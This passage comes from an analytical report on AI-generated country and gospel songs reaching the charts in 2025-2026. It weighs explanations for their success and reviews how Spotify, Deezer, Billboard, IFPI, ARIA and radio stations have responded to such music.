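But the theory explains only how an AI song can pass as ordinary, not why people bought this one when thousands of equally ordinary songs, by humans and by AI, sold almost nothing. Generators can also handle styles other than country. In 2026, Nashville writers offered the country singer Joe Nichols a song, and after hearing a Suno version he sent it back, complaining that it was "too pop".

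### Listeners who don't ask who is singing

Jennie Hayes Kurtz's explanation is that many country fans are passive listeners who don't care whether AI made a song. Comments on Breaking Rust's videos partly support this. An article on the digital newsstand Youboox quotes one person who didn't know "if this is a real guy" but counted the songs among their favorites, and another who liked the song "NO MATTER WHO CREATED IT". But the commenters who asked the singer to go on tour weren't passive listeners, and they thought he was a real person.

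Langer also mistook an AI-generated singer for a real one. A young player put on a Cain Walker song in the team gym in India, and within a day Langer had listened to everything Walker had released. He thought the voice had "lived a thousand hard miles" and recommended it to friends and colleagues until one of them told him that AI had made the music. He found this troubling, but he still listens to Walker. Langer is Australian, so his reaction is poor evidence about American country fans, but it shows that someone can care a great deal about a singer's life and still be fooled.

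The passive-listener theory also doesn't explain why "Walk My Walk" led country's sales chart but was missing from its streaming chart. A person who leaves a playlist running adds streams, but has to decide to buy a download, which costs about a dollar. If passive listening were the main cause, the song should have done better on the streaming chart. The theory is more consistent with total streams, since AI acts have a larger share of streams in country than in pop or R&B.

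Trigger, who writes Saving Country Music, has changed his mind about whether the public cares if a song is AI. In November 2025, he told readers that most consumers didn't care, and he expected AI to have virtually taken over music by the second quarter of 2026. In January, he argued in *What These New Fake Miranda Lambert, Chris Stapleton Songs Say About AI* (2026) that a flood of bad AI content was turning people against the technology, and cited a YouGov poll in which only 5% of Americans trusted AI a lot. By July, he was telling readers that most people did care, and that the public had been a bigger obstacle to AI music than lawsuits or regulation.

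His change of mind is more persuasive than the poll. People can distrust AI in general and still enjoy an AI-generated song, as Langer does, especially if nobody has told them that AI made it.

### Country as an easy target

Saving Country Music suspects that makers of AI songs choose country because a high chart position there is cheap and gets noticed. The site compares this to "Old Town Road", which Lil Nas X submitted as country partly to cause a stir. It says hardly anyone paid attention when the song entered the country chart, but Billboard's decision to remove it made it the biggest hit of 2019. By this reasoning, a maker who wants publicity would choose a genre whose fans will be outraged.

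There is some evidence that songs need fewer downloads to chart highly in country than in at least one other genre. About 1,000 downloads put Cain Walker at No. 3 on the country sales chart in November 2025. Roughly the same number put the AI act Enlly Blue only at No. 15 on the rock sales chart, in October according to Mixmag Asia. These are two songs in different weeks, so the usual gap between the charts could be smaller.

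The publicity was out of proportion to the sales, and inaccurate reports added to it. Mower, in *Coming For Your Writers Rooms Nashville*, puts "Walk My Walk" at No. 1 on Billboard's all-genre sales chart, where it reached sixth at most. Readers would have thought it had outsold every other song in the United States, including pop hits.

The maker of a newer act seeks attention more openly. Trigger (2026), in *New Fake AI Artist River Cain Uses Conflict to Market Itself*, describes an AI country singer whose maker stirs up controversy to get engagement on social media. Trigger is a hostile critic, but this example involves an AI country act, unlike "Old Town Road".

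Saving Country Music adds two weaker reasons. It says some country fans are "notoriously gullible", but offers no evidence. It also says Billboard lets almost anything onto its country charts. That is hard to reconcile with Billboard's removal of "Old Town Road", although the site thinks Billboard has become more permissive since.

A more serious problem is that no maker of an AI country hit has publicly said they chose the genre for these reasons. Taylor's apparent history suggests a simpler reason. According to the AP, Defbeatsai was among several X-rated AI country acts that spread across social media in 2024, well before "Walk My Walk" topped a chart. Dirty lyrics are probably funnier in a style that people think of as wholesome. Whoever made those songs already knew how to generate country music and may have just continued with cleaner lyrics.

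### The same explanations in other genres

An explanation for AI hits in country music should also fit other genres. If it predicts AI hits in genres that have had few, it is incomplete.

| Explanation | Where else it predicts AI hits | What has happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Formulaic songs | Blues, dance music, much of pop | Eddie Dalton did well in blues; the biggest hits in dance and pop came from human performers using AI |
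| Passive listeners | Ambient and other background music | No well-known chart places, but such music seldom reaches the song charts anyway |
| Easy target | Genres with low sales and protective fans, such as gospel, folk and jazz | Gospel has had several; folk and jazz have no well-known cases |

The easy-target explanation fits dance music best. The other two predict plenty of AI personas there, because dance tracks are at least as repetitive as country songs and listeners already expect music made with machines. The easy-target explanation doesn't, because it assumes that creators want publicity, and an AI dance act is hardly news. It also fits gospel, where a singer without a soul makes an even better story than in country.

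The explanation works less well for folk and jazz, whose fans would surely object to AI songs. A No. 1 in jazz might be easy to get, but few newspapers would put it in a headline, so perhaps a target has to be popular as well as easy. Adding that condition is reasonable, but it comes after the fact, and with enough added conditions the explanation could fit any list of hits.

The three explanations can all be true at once, even if country fans don't like AI. Country songs may be easy to generate because they follow a formula, listeners may not notice the AI because they aren't paying attention, and the maker may have chosen country over blues for the publicity.

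### "Three chords and the truth"

Some musicians think country will recover by becoming more like its slogan, "three chords and the truth". Jordan expects a new wave of artists who do things "the old school way" and show emotion, which she thinks will be harder for AI to copy. "That might save the genre," she said, according to VICE. The band Little Big Town has a similar view. In September 2026, Gawley (2026) called the band's new album its "most raw and real record to date" in *Little Big Town Discusses Embracing Imperfection and Rejecting AI*.

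Langer's column contains the best example of what they mean. For years, Stephen Wilson Jr. resisted his father's advice to go into music. He became a songwriter only after his father died, and then made a double album called *Son of Dad*. Langer can feel what every word means to Wilson on stage. Cain Walker's songs move Langer too, but it bothers him that Walker isn't a person and the lyrics can't come from personal experience.

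A rough voice alone won't protect anyone, because a generator can imitate a crack in the voice as easily as a perfect note. Breaking Rust's appeal is a rough voice singing about scars, and it fooled many people. The lack of detail in "Walk My Walk" is a better clue that the song is AI-generated, but someone could fix that by typing in lyrics about a real father, as Telisha Jones does with her poems. The maker still can't supply a singer who had that father, and this matters only to listeners who know about the singer's life.

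They are most likely to know it at a concert. Shelly Berg, dean of the University of Miami's music school, told the AP that AI is "light years away" from the energy between a performer and an audience. Nichols calls live music "our last frontier" but complains that other singers at festivals already perform with Auto-Tune, software that corrects pitch.

Most of the people who predict a return to real experience make their living from it, and they have no sales figures to support their prediction. Langer's own habits suggest a less dramatic outcome, since he listens both to Wilson, who interests him as a person, and to Walker, whose songs he likes.

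### Suno demos in Nashville

Many country songs written by people now go through an AI music generator before anyone records them. Songwriters who don't perform need a demo, a rough recording that lets a singer hear how a song might sound. Making a good one used to take a singer and some musicians. Now a writer can sing into a phone over a guitar, upload the result to a generator and describe the production. A songwriter who commented on Saving Country Music does this because no country musicians live nearby. The AI replaces the writer's voice and fills out the arrangement, and the writer keeps revising until it sounds right.

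In July 2026 Joe Nichols described how his single "Say La V" came about. According to Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools*, Brett Warren, Jason Sellers and Lance Miller wrote the song as a joke, found a catchy melody and had Suno produce a demo. Nichols rejected it but kept humming the tune. He eventually recorded a version meant to sound more country and released it on 17 July.

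Nichols says that people wrote "Say La V" and that he sang it, which would mean the song isn't AI-generated. Even "AI-assisted" may be too strong if nothing from Suno remains in the recording. But Suno generated a demo before Nichols sang the song, and the demo was catchy enough to stay in his head. Nobody could tell from the finished record how much of his phrasing came from it.

Nichols also runs his own songs through Suno to discover his "blind spots" and whether the songs come back as, say, bluesy gospel or bluegrass. He doesn't let it build anything for him. If enough writers test their songs this way, they may start to favor the ones a generator handles well. Human country would then sound more like AI country and follow the formula Robinson describes more closely.

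Nichols thinks the practice is widespread and that singers who deny it are "lying through their teeth", though he allows that some may not know what their writers and producers have used. *They're Lying Through Their Teeth* (Piner, 2026) gives a similar account of the interview. Nichols's claim is hard to check because he named nobody. But it matches what songwriters have told Robinson off the record, and Nichols made it openly while admitting to using Suno himself.

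Trigger, who wants AI songs off the charts, can accept AI demos as long as nobody sells them. But he objects that record companies are suing Suno for copying their recordings while their own artists use it. He also asks whether a song written and played by people but shaped by a Suno demo should carry an AI label.

Other country musicians were divided in the second half of 2026. In The Bobby Bones Show's *BOBBYCAST #644* (2026), Niko Moon discussed how AI could reshape country and called this one of the most interesting times in history. WKDQ's *Miranda Lambert Admits A.I. in Music Is ‘Terrifying’* reports that Lambert found AI in songwriting rooms "terrifying" and was wary of using it in her own writing, though she was trying to keep an open mind. Piner (2026) reports in *Retiring Country Music Star Warns the Genre "Is Gonna Completely Suck"* that Wheeler Walker Jr., a singer of X-rated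 country songs, announced his retirement with insults for AI, country star Luke Bryan and Nashville's songwriters. Walker has more reason than most to resent AI, since Taste of Country thought Defbeatsai's songs sounded a lot like his.

Since releasing his latest single, Bryan had already faced accusations that he used AI to write songs. *Luke Bryan Denies "Frustrating" Allegation That He Uses AI to Write Songs* (Gawley, 2026) reports that he denied them and called them frustrating. Jordan had worried about this kind of accusation, asking whether anyone would still believe that she wrote her own songs. A writer with dated drafts and recordings of the writing sessions could answer it fairly well, but a singer who records other people's songs would have to ask the writers and trust their answers.

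## What platforms, chart compilers and radio stations have changed

During 2026, streaming services and chart compilers began to treat AI songs differently from human ones. These changes can show why the songs succeeded. If a gospel persona loses most of its listeners when a service stops recommending it, they were probably finding it through recommendations, whereas if it keeps them, they were seeking it out. Although the companies have said a lot about their rules, they have so far said very little about the results.

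### Spotify's AI Persona badge

Early in 2026 Spotify said it "does not promote or penalise tracks created using AI tools". The Post Millennial quoted that statement in a story about Sienna Rose, an AI soul singer with nearly three million monthly listeners. On 11 August Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles whose public identity doesn't represent a real person. Since mid-September it has excluded badged profiles from its recommendations by default, in both editorial and personalised playlists.

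People can still search for a persona's songs, and its followers may also get them recommended. Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency* describes the recommendation exception as covering anyone who has actively engaged with the act.

Makers of AI artist profiles can apply Spotify's badge themselves. If they don't, Spotify may apply one reading "Likely AI Persona". Human reviewers work alongside detection tools and start with the profiles that have the largest audiences, according to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*. Spotify notifies the artist, who can disclose or appeal. Users can tap the badge to see whether the maker volunteered the information.

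Spotify's announcement didn't specify what evidence would win an appeal. Spotify's separate "Verified" badge for human artists relies on evidence such as social media links, concert dates and merchandise, according to RAIN News. If reviewers want the same evidence in an appeal, a shy person who records at home could have trouble proving they are human.

The AI Persona badge depends on the singer's identity, not how the music was made. Nialler9's *Spotify to start tagging AI artists on the platform* calls this a glaring problem, because AI-generated songs can escape the badge. Telisha Jones could presumably release Xania Monet's recordings under her own name and photograph and stay in the recommendations. A cartoon singer might also escape the badge, since Spotify's reviewers look for photorealistic identities. Solomon Ray, with his fedora and biography, fits that description much more closely.

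### What happened after September

Spotify reported in an update on 20 October that it had added badges to thousands of profiles and taken more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026). The company finds such tracks by combining several signals, including listeners' behavior, upload patterns and other firms' AI detectors.

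News stories about the update also said that Spotify had removed 75 million tracks altogether. That number is probably a year old. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* says Spotify announced the same total in September 2025, long before the badge existed.

These figures count tracks and profiles, not streams for any badged act before and after mid-September, so they can't show whether the exclusion hurt those acts. Monet's streams had already fallen by more than half by March, and the badge can't explain that drop. On 2 November, several weeks after the exclusion began, the Suno-made "Tell Me, How Is Heaven?" was No. 1 on iTunes. An AI religious song could evidently still sell downloads, but that is weak evidence about streaming, and the act behind the song, May the Lord Studio, may not have had a badge.

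### Deezer and the other services

Deezer applies its rules to the recording, so Jones couldn't avoid them by using her own name. It launched its detection software in January 2025 and began tagging fully AI-generated music that June. It also removes such tracks from its recommendations and its editors' playlists.

Sienna Rose's music was on both Deezer and Spotify early in 2026, when their policies were furthest apart. Deezer had flagged many of the songs and removed such tracks from its recommendations, according to Particle News' *Deezer Flags Sienna Rose's Music as AI*. On Spotify, the act had 2.6 to 2.8 million monthly listeners and three songs on the US Viral 50 list. A comparison with the act's Deezer audience, adjusted for Deezer's much smaller number of users, would be more informative. The singer Selena Gomez had also used one of the songs in an Instagram post, which probably led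 people to look for it on Spotify.

The main services now have quite different rules, according to Music Business Worldwide and Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*:

| Service | How it identifies AI music | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Makers' disclosures and reviews of artist profiles | Badges personas and stops recommending them by default |
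| Deezer | Detection software | Tags fully AI-generated tracks, stops recommending them and lets users hide them |
| Apple Music | Declarations by labels and distributors | Tags declared music |
| Tidal | Detection software | Tags fully AI-generated tracks and pays them no royalties |
| Qobuz | Detection software | Tags AI tracks and removes those that impersonate artists or manipulate streams |

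Apple announced in August that it would start labeling AI music by the end of 2026, KOTA reports. Apple evidently doesn't bar AI songs from its iTunes chart, since one reached No. 1 in November. Houghton says that Apple Music and Amazon Music require legal proof that an AI tool's makers had consent to use their training data. If Apple strictly enforced such a rule in its download store, a Suno song would have had trouble getting in, because Universal and Sony are still suing Suno for copyright infringement.

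Some distributors block AI-generated songs before release. In April, Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore said they automatically block tracks made even partly with unlicensed generators, which they call "pirate studios". Anyone they turn away can try another distributor.

### Billboard and the charts that exclude AI songs

Billboard had not banned AI songs as of late August 2026, according to RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026). Billboard can already identify many of them because it checks songs on its charts with Deezer's detection tool.

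On 25 August, Luminate (2026), which supplies Billboard's chart data, announced that its CONNECT database could flag AI-generated songs and artists worldwide. It had identified thousands of items, but customers couldn't yet see the labels, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*. The labels may soon make AI-generated songs easier to count, and once customers can see them, comparing the genre charts fairly will be much easier.

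On 29 July, the three major record companies and eight others proposed that charts go further and drop any recording made with generative AI if there is reason to believe that it fails any of six conditions. The recording must be substantially human-made, use only authorized and lawful AI services, and raise no suspicion of manipulated plays. It must also comply with copyright and similar laws, follow the AI service's terms, and carry any AI label that the law or industry standards require.

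IFPI (2026), the recording industry's global body, adopted the conditions the next day. It has applied them to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and is working with 24 more national charts, including those of Germany, France and South Korea. The list also includes Sweden, which decided early in 2026 to exclude AI songs, but no US or British chart.

Australia's rule took effect with the chart dated 31 August. ARIA (2026), the industry association that compiles the chart, excludes wholly AI-generated tracks but accepts recordings in which AI had a supporting role. Humans must have written the song and performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments, according to Fortune (2026). AI backing vocals are allowed. ARIA can remove a song retrospectively and take back its awards, and artists can contest a decision with evidence.

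By this test, every AI persona on the gospel and country charts would be ineligible, including Monet, whose lyrics are written by a person. Joe Nichols's "Say La V" would qualify despite its Suno demo. Blanco Brown's version of "Walk My Walk" is harder to classify, because a man sings it but nobody knows whether a person wrote the original lyrics.

Hypebot's opinion piece *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticized the new rules for ignoring AI-assisted writing. Five days later, ARIA's requirement that humans write the song appeared to close that gap, but it will be difficult to enforce. A detector can look for traces of an AI generator in the audio, but a ChatGPT lyric sung by a human leaves no such traces.

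Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer", which has AI vocals and drums, had spent 16 weeks among the top 20 singles by Australian acts and was still fourth the week ARIA announced the rule. It looks ineligible under the new definitions, so it could show whether a chart place helps keep a song popular. If its airplay and streams fell faster after it left the chart than those of similar songs that stayed, the chart place had probably been helping.

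Excluding AI songs also makes a chart a less reliable guide to what people like. An AI song could be the most-played song in Australia and still be missing from the ARIA chart. This complicates comparisons between countries, because an AI song's absence from the ARIA chart may reflect the rule, while its absence from a Billboard chart more likely means that too few people bought or played it.

### Why country radio has mostly stayed away

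iHeartMedia, the largest radio company in the United States, decided in 2025 not to include AI-generated music on its stations or podcasts. Romel Murphy, who manages Xania Monet, called this gatekeeping in a Billboard discussion that December, according to Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW*. He said 1.6 million fans a week were listening to the song when an executive "made the decision to shut it down".

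iHeart's policy covers all AI-generated music, so its stations would not have played "Walk My Walk" however much country fans liked it. The policy is therefore not evidence that country listeners are more hostile to AI-generated music than R&B or gospel listeners.

Country programmers also point to their audience. The consultant Joel Raab says research shows that listeners dislike AI voices, which fits Luminate's national survey, but in the remark TechRound reports, he doesn't specify what kind of research he means. Low scores for unidentified clips would show that listeners dislike the sound, whereas people who tell a pollster they don't want AI singers may dislike only the idea.

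Radio programmers also have a reason to be cautious even if most listeners don't mind AI songs. Suppose 10% of a station's audience loves an AI song, 70% doesn't care and 20% dislikes it enough to change stations. The 10% could easily put the song at the top of a download chart, since the others don't have to buy it. But a station that airs the song plays it to everyone listening, so it would lose a fifth of its audience for three minutes, perhaps longer.

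Other stations have taken the risk. Adult R&B stations played Monet, and Australian stations played Fawaz's dance track. ARIA has since asked radio stations to adopt rules like its own. If they agree, AI songs could disappear from Australian radio even if listeners' tastes don't change.

### Labels, exclusion and listeners' choices

The case for labels is easier to make. In the Billboard discussion, Willie Stiggers, who heads the Black Music Action Coalition, compared them to the Parental Advisory stickers on albums and said many people don't know they are listening to AI. In the survey by Deezer and Ipsos, 80% of respondents wanted labels on AI music. Labels could also help human musicians. Saving Country Music points out that a reliable way to identify AI tracks would protect people falsely accused of using AI.

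In July the industry agreed on two voluntary labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". A song counts as "AI-Generated" if AI made all of it, the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. Honest makers will presumably use the labels, but people who pass off an invented singer as real have little reason to.

Stiggers also wants AI acts off the charts that humans compete on. One argument for limiting AI acts is that their songs draw on the same royalty pool as human musicians. In February, artists' groups wrote in an open letter, "Say No To Suno", that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists", according to Michigan Public. Tidal's refusal to pay royalties addresses this directly, while removing a song from a chart helps only if the lost publicity reduces its streams.

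IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, also argues that charts "celebrate human artistry and endeavour" as well as track sales. That is a fair reason to exclude AI songs from a prize, but a less convincing one to exclude them from a chart that people use to find out what is popular. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, still describes ARIA's chart as "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes". The Miami Herald gives an earlier example of a chart lagging behind what people were listening to. Billboard had been slow to count YouTube plays, so the rapper YoungBoy Never Broke Again looked like an emerging star on its album chart when he was already one of the biggest acts on YouTube.

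Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, objects more broadly that exclusion protects "a production class instead of listener taste". Streaming services already learn from what people skip and save, so they could let their software rank AI songs that nobody likes low. They could also penalize fake streams and mass uploads, whoever is responsible. Geudens accepts a label on a persona but sees no reason to remove the music from recommendations, and thinks that if people need a label before they dislike a song, the label isn't measuring quality.

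He is right that skips would deal with a lot of bad music, but people can reasonably care about things they can't hear. A churchgoer who wants to hear someone's testimony isn't wrong to lose interest when she learns that the singer doesn't exist. Recommendations also don't depend only on listeners' choices. A service has to decide which unknown songs to try, and each place it gives Solomon Ray is one that a human newcomer doesn't get.

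Saving Country Music replies to Murphy that fans can still play whatever they like, and that stations should be equally free to choose. This argument works for radio and for Spotify, where the songs remain available. It works less well for charts, which are supposed to report other people's choices.

The record companies' proposal raises the strongest worry that new rules will protect established interests. Under it, a chart could reject a song that a human wrote and sang if the drums came from an unauthorized generator. The companies behind the proposal sell licenses to AI services, and some are suing Suno. ARIA's published summary lists only the tests for human involvement and manipulation, which are closer to what most listeners probably care about. Spotify's exclusion is harder to describe as protecting stars, because unknown human singers need recommendations more than famous ones do.

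### Separating demand from promotion

Spotify's change could provide a good test if the company, or enough makers, released weekly streaming figures for badged acts. Researchers could then compare the summer of 2026 with the weeks after mid-September. The comparison should leave out the spring, when many musicians complained that their streams fell sharply as Spotify introduced the Verified badge, and end before Christmas songs distort religious listening.

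They would also need human acts of similar size, age and genre for comparison. Spotify reviewed the largest personas first, and an act that has just become popular often declines without any help. The calculation would be:

effect of the new rule = change in AI acts' streams − change in similar human acts' streams

If the AI acts' streams fell by 45% and the human acts' by 10%, the rule would account for about 35 percentage points of the AI acts' decline. That wouldn't prove their popularity was artificial, because human newcomers depend on recommendations too. If similar human acts get 35% of their streams from recommendations, the AI acts needed promotion no more than they did, but if the human figure is 15%, the AI acts needed it much more.

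The badge and the exclusion arrived together, so researchers would have to separate their effects as well. Searches and users' own saved songs would help, since Spotify still allows both but now shows the badge there. Apple's planned labels could provide another check if Apple keeps recommending the songs. The pattern across services would narrow down the cause:

| What happens to AI acts, compared with similar human acts | Most likely explanation |
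|---|---|
| Streams fall on Spotify, almost entirely those from recommendations | Promotion had been bringing in listeners |
| Streams from searches and saved songs on Spotify also fall at once | The badge puts people off |
| Streams fall on every service | Curiosity has worn off |
| Streams hardly fall anywhere | Listeners seek the songs out |

Researchers could then compare genres. If gospel and country fans are more willing to listen to AI singers, personas in those genres should keep more of their searches and saved songs after the badge appears than pop and R&B personas do. If country personas mostly benefited from people leaving playlists running, they should lose the most streams from recommendations. Researchers could start with Breaking Rust, which still had a large weekly audience months after the publicity about "Walk My Walk".
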